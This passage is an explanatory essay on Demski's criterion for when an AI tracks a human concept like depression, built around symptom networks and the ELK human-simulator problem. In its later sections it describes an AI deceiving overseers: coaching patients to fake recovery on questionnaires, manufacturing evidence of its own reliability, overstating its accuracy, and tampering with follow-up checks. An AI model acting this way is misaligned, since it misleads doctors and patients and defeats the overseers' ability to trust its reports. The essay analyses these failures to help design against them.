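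An AI that models only the links could then answer the doctor by checking whether the patient's symptoms are keeping each other going. Suppose the father of a newborn sleeps badly, is exhausted and can't concentrate. If these symptoms would disappear within a week of the baby sleeping through the night, he isn't in a stable state, and the AI would answer no. A human simulator that saw only his questionnaire would answer yes, because his symptoms match those of a depressed patient.

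The stronger the links between symptoms, the more clearly people divide into depressed and not depressed. In the survey, 82% of people had either none of the symptoms or all three. If agreement counted 81 times as much as disagreement, instead of nine, the figure would be about 98%, and almost everyone would be clearly depressed or clearly not. With weak links, many people would fall in between, with no natural place to draw the line. Clusters of symptoms can also overlap. In a network that Marsman and colleagues reproduce, trouble sleeping belongs to both depression and generalised anxiety, and connects them.

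Alternatively, "depression" might be like "jade", which names two different minerals, nephrite and jadeite, that are both tough and take a fine polish. Some patients' symptoms may have a common cause, while other patients' symptoms sustain each other. Either group could produce the same survey figures.

A doctor needs to tell the two kinds of patient apart, whereas a carver can often ignore the difference between the minerals. Suppose the 990 people were an equal mixture of the two groups. The insomnia pill would reduce fatigue from 17% to 7% in one group and leave it at 17% in the other, so the overall average would be about 12%. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the pill helps everybody a little. On this option the AI can truthfully answer "yes" for both kinds of patient, but it should also say which kind the patient is.

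The remaining option is that "depression" refers to nothing because no single hidden condition underlies it, but the word doesn't require one. Mental health professionals disagree about whether most symptoms share a cause but still diagnose depression, so a single cause is hardly part of what they mean. If patients defer to them about the word, as Burge's patient did about "arthritis", it isn't part of what patients mean either. As with miasma, a plain "no" would also do harm, because a patient might conclude that she needed no help.

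### A variable that people would trust

Demski begins his solution by considering how an AI without a variable for depression might try to help, rather than by finding the referent. The AI could adopt the goal "convince humans depression has been cured", which he calls a failure mode of trying to influence a hidden variable that one doesn't share. If it used the human model instead, it would ignore what it knows about the links and treat patients badly.

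Demski thinks that Wentworth's idea of translating between the two models is nearly right. But there may be no good translation, as with the ghost, and he would like the AI's goal to handle this case without an extra rule. He also doubts that the people receiving help have a strong reason to want a translation, and thinks they want an AI whose estimates they can rely on.

He therefore says that the AI tracks depression if, according to people's own beliefs, its estimates correlate robustly with the true value of the variable. The AI need not use people's model. Demski explicitly rules out using correlation with people's estimates as the test, since an AI could achieve that by fooling them.

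People can believe that someone else tracks depression better than they do. Demski imagines a practising psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a doctorate in research psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that has led to better treatments. Suppose the doctor thinks that her own diagnoses are right for 80% of patients and the psychiatrist's for 95%, and that their mistakes are independent. She starts from even odds and judges that the patient is not depressed, but the psychiatrist judges that he is. By her own lights, the probability that he is depressed is now

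(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.19 / 0.23 ≈ 83%

According to her own model, she should trust the psychiatrist over herself, and she could have the same reason to trust an AI. She doesn't have to understand the theory. Demski wants AIs to pursue people's values using models that people believe track the things they care about.

### Could an AI pass by fooling people?

Suppose an AI coaches patients to give cheerful answers on questionnaires, and the doctor concludes that they have recovered. An AI whose goal was to agree with her estimate would have succeeded. Demski's criterion rules this out as long as she knows about the coaching, because she wouldn't expect an estimate based on coached answers to track depression.

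But if she doesn't know, she may go on trusting it. The psychiatrist's credentials are only evidence of reliability, and an AI that people reward for seeming reliable has an incentive to produce such evidence. This is the human simulator problem again, now applied to judgments of the AI's reliability, and Demski says in a comment below his post that feedback on outputs alone cannot expose it. He allows people to examine the AI's design when deciding whether to trust it, though perhaps not what it has learned. The criterion describes what people should want from an AI, but they would still need something like a solution to ELK to know whether they had it.

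The criterion also permits mistakes that involve no deception. The woman with the attic might expect a famous medium to track her grandmother's mood better than she can. She would then judge that the medium meets the criterion, although there is no ghost.

Something similar can happen with depression. In the survey, someone who knew every symptom exactly could predict θ with a correlation of about 0.82, where 1 would be perfect. A doctor who believes in a hidden condition will expect a brilliant psychiatrist with a scanner to do better. If the network account is true, the rest of θ is noise, and nobody can do better. An AI that claimed a correlation of 0.95 would look better to this doctor than an honest one that reported 0.82.

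Demski accepts that judgements of accuracy are subjective here, because hidden variables may not objectively exist. So the criterion doesn't strictly need a fact about depression outside the human model. But without such a fact, an AI could meet the criterion without tracking anything. Depression does have consequences that people can check without deciding what it is. A year later the doctor can find out whether her patients are sleeping, have returned to work or have relapsed. An AI that had only coached the patients would do badly on these checks, unless it had also tampered with the follow-up. Demski even allows that people, by their own standards, might eventually drop the variable "depression" and state their goals in terms of outcomes like these.

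In the meantime, the AI can give the doctor an answer that is correct under every option: "Your patient's insomnia, fatigue and poor concentration have been keeping one another going for months. Most doctors would call this depression. Treating the insomnia will probably ease the rest." If she later asks whether he is cured, an AI that understands the links should tell her about them as well as the symptoms, because a patient whose symptoms have all gone could fall ill again after a few bad nights if the links are as strong as ever.
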